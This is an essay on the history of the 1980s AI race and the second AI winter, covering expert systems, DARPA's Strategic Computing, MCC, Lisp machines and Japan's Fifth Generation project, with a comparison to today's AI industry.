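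People had to write the systems' rules, which was slow work. Writing 475 rules for MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, took twenty person-years. DARPA planned systems with 30,000 rules, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at that rate. It also wanted them to apply 12,000 rules a second, up from between 50 and 100, but faster computers would not have shortened the interviews with specialists needed to write the rules.

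A finished system was also of little use outside its field. DARPA tried to solve this by paying two California start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general tools that a programmer could load with knowledge of any field. Teknowledge's tool arrived late and incomplete, and the company couldn't sell it. IntelliCorp's researchers improved separate parts of their tool but never got them to work together. Both companies went back to building systems for one client at a time. Feigenbaum, who had helped found both, later conceded that the first generation of expert systems was narrow, brittle and isolated.

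### Lisp machines

Many American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed to handle symbols, such as words and rules, rather than numbers. Lisp programs constantly check what kind of data they are using and reclaim memory they no longer need. Ordinary computers did these tasks slowly, so several companies built Lisp machines, which had special hardware for them.

This worked for a few years, but the market was tiny. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. If a new processor cost $50 million to design, that would add about $7,100 to the cost of each of 7,000 machines, but only $100 to each of 500,000 ordinary workstations. Makers of general-purpose chips could therefore afford to improve them much more often, and ordinary workstations soon ran Lisp well enough.

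Many customers didn't want Lisp. General Motors, an investor in Teknowledge, insisted on expert systems written in C, a more common language. Texas Monthly reports that 70% of MCC's programs for computer-aided design used Lisp between 1985 and 1988, but none of the companies paying for the research ever adopted it.

### The second AI winter

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. The first came in the 1970s. After a harsh review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government stopped supporting AI research at most universities, and by 1976 DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition research. At a conference in 1984, leading researchers warned that inflated hopes would cause another winter.

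The first cuts to Strategic Computing came when the US government was trying to reduce its budget deficit and DARPA's leaders had other priorities, and they had little to do with AI's performance. One of those priorities, an aircraft that would fly into the stratosphere, received $100 million in 1987. The 1983 plan for Strategic Computing called for about $150 million a year, but the programme got only about $104 million in 1986 and $102 million in 1987. The cuts halved the budget for new computer designs but barely reduced funding for AI software.

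Doubts about AI itself had more effect from late 1987, when Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He had argued that AI had no unifying principles and that expert systems succeeded through clever specialised programming. According to IntelliCorp's lead researcher, Schwartz summoned contractors one by one to a large dining hall and gave each at most fifteen minutes to justify its funding. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp learned that they would get no new contracts. But Schwartz favoured the parallel computers, which were making better progress, and total spending on Strategic Computing rose to its peak of $132 million in 1988.

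MCC's members lost patience sooner. *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986) reported that "beating Japan" was no longer among MCC's objectives by March 1986. Later that year, the Los Angeles Times reported that researchers felt pressure to deliver usable technology faster. A vice-president of Honeywell, a founding member, told Texas Monthly that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years "and didn't get anything for it". Other members cut back because their own mainframe business was collapsing. By the mid-1990s, almost 40% of MCC's budget came from government, up from nothing at the start.

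Britain treated Alvey as a completed experiment and didn't continue it in the same form. Japan finished its ten-year plan and built working parallel computers, but few people wanted them because ordinary machines had become much faster. In 1992 MITI offered to give the project's software away.

### What continued under other names

Speech recognition did better than expert systems. The sound of a word varies from one speaker to the next, so researchers used hidden Markov models, which learn from recordings how likely each speech sound is to produce a given signal. They also used statistics on which words tend to follow one another, which helped distinguish words that sound the same. For example, "right" is far more likely than "write" after "turn".

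In January 1986, a system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987, a system could recognise 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though it took ten times as long as the speech. Systems with 10,000-word vocabularies were running by the end of the programme. These were early successes of machine learning, although many people thought of them simply as speech technology. Small-scale work on neural networks also continued, and by the early 1990s one network had learned to steer a Carnegie Mellon van from examples of a person driving.

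Planning software survived where it saved time. The US Navy's Pacific Fleet used an expert system to monitor its ships' readiness and help assign them to tasks. The system did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff about 15 hours, and the fleet didn't need it to be good at anything else.

Projects with more general aims mostly shrank or changed their goals. DARPA cancelled its autonomous land vehicle and its electronic assistant for fighter pilots, though parts of both remained useful. Strategic Computing became a programme for "high performance computing", with scientific "grand challenges" as its goal instead of machine intelligence. One exception was Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of everyday assumptions. MCC funded it for ten years without knowing whether it would work, largely because of the determination of Cyc's director, Doug Lenat.

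The change of names makes the winter look more severe than it was. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worked on a system for running an aircraft carrier below decks. When a colleague asked how much AI it contained, he said "none". Roland and Shiman take this to mean that Newell stopped counting anything as AI once it was in practical use. If many people thought this way, funding for "AI" would have fallen partly because they had stopped calling successful work AI.

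### What rivalry did and didn't do

Rivalry with Japan helped start the push, but it couldn't keep companies and governments paying for AI that didn't work well enough. MCC is the best evidence, because its members were spending their own money. They stopped talking about beating Japan six years before the Fifth Generation project ended, so they weren't simply reacting to its failure.

Strategic Computing is weaker evidence. Its budget fell because of the deficit but then recovered, and the program lasted the full ten years. By the time it ended, the Japanese project had failed and expert systems had disappointed their buyers, so it is hard to say which of the two mattered more to Congress.

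Events in the chip industry suggest that rivalry itself hadn't disappeared. Japanese companies were taking a large share of the memory chip market, and from the late 1980s DARPA helped fund Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, to resist them. Fear of Japan still attracted public money where Japan was winning sales, but in AI there were few sales to lose.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. This fits with the lack of returns, since a product that nobody can yet build earns nothing. It also means that a stronger rival might have prolonged the funding without leading to intelligent machines.

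The projects closest to general intelligence suffered most when people lost faith in them, as the long-shot explanation predicts. Some researchers, including Lenat and the few who stayed with neural networks, kept working out of curiosity, but on far smaller budgets than during the race.

### How far the comparison applies today

The most important difference today is that AI has customers. The US Department of Commerce estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. Anthropic alone now takes in about that much every five days, before adjusting for inflation. More than a billion people use AI. Developers could still have a business without the fear of a foreign rival, which was largely not true of Teknowledge and the makers of Lisp machines.

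Today's models also avoid the main weakness of expert systems. They learn from data, so nobody has to write 30,000 rules, and one model can answer questions about both medicine and disk drives. Foreign competition is also stronger, since Chinese models already compete with American ones for the same users, while the Fifth Generation project never took many customers from American companies.

Private money is a less important difference between the 1980s race and today's than it seems. Private companies funded MCC and cut back within a few years, while the government kept Strategic Computing going for a decade. Private investors can provide far more money than DARPA did, but they can also withdraw it faster.

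Large savings for some users don't guarantee that suppliers will prosper. XCON was saving its owner $40 million a year not long before the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Today's developers have far more customers than the AI companies of the 1980s, but they have also committed to far larger contracts for computing power.
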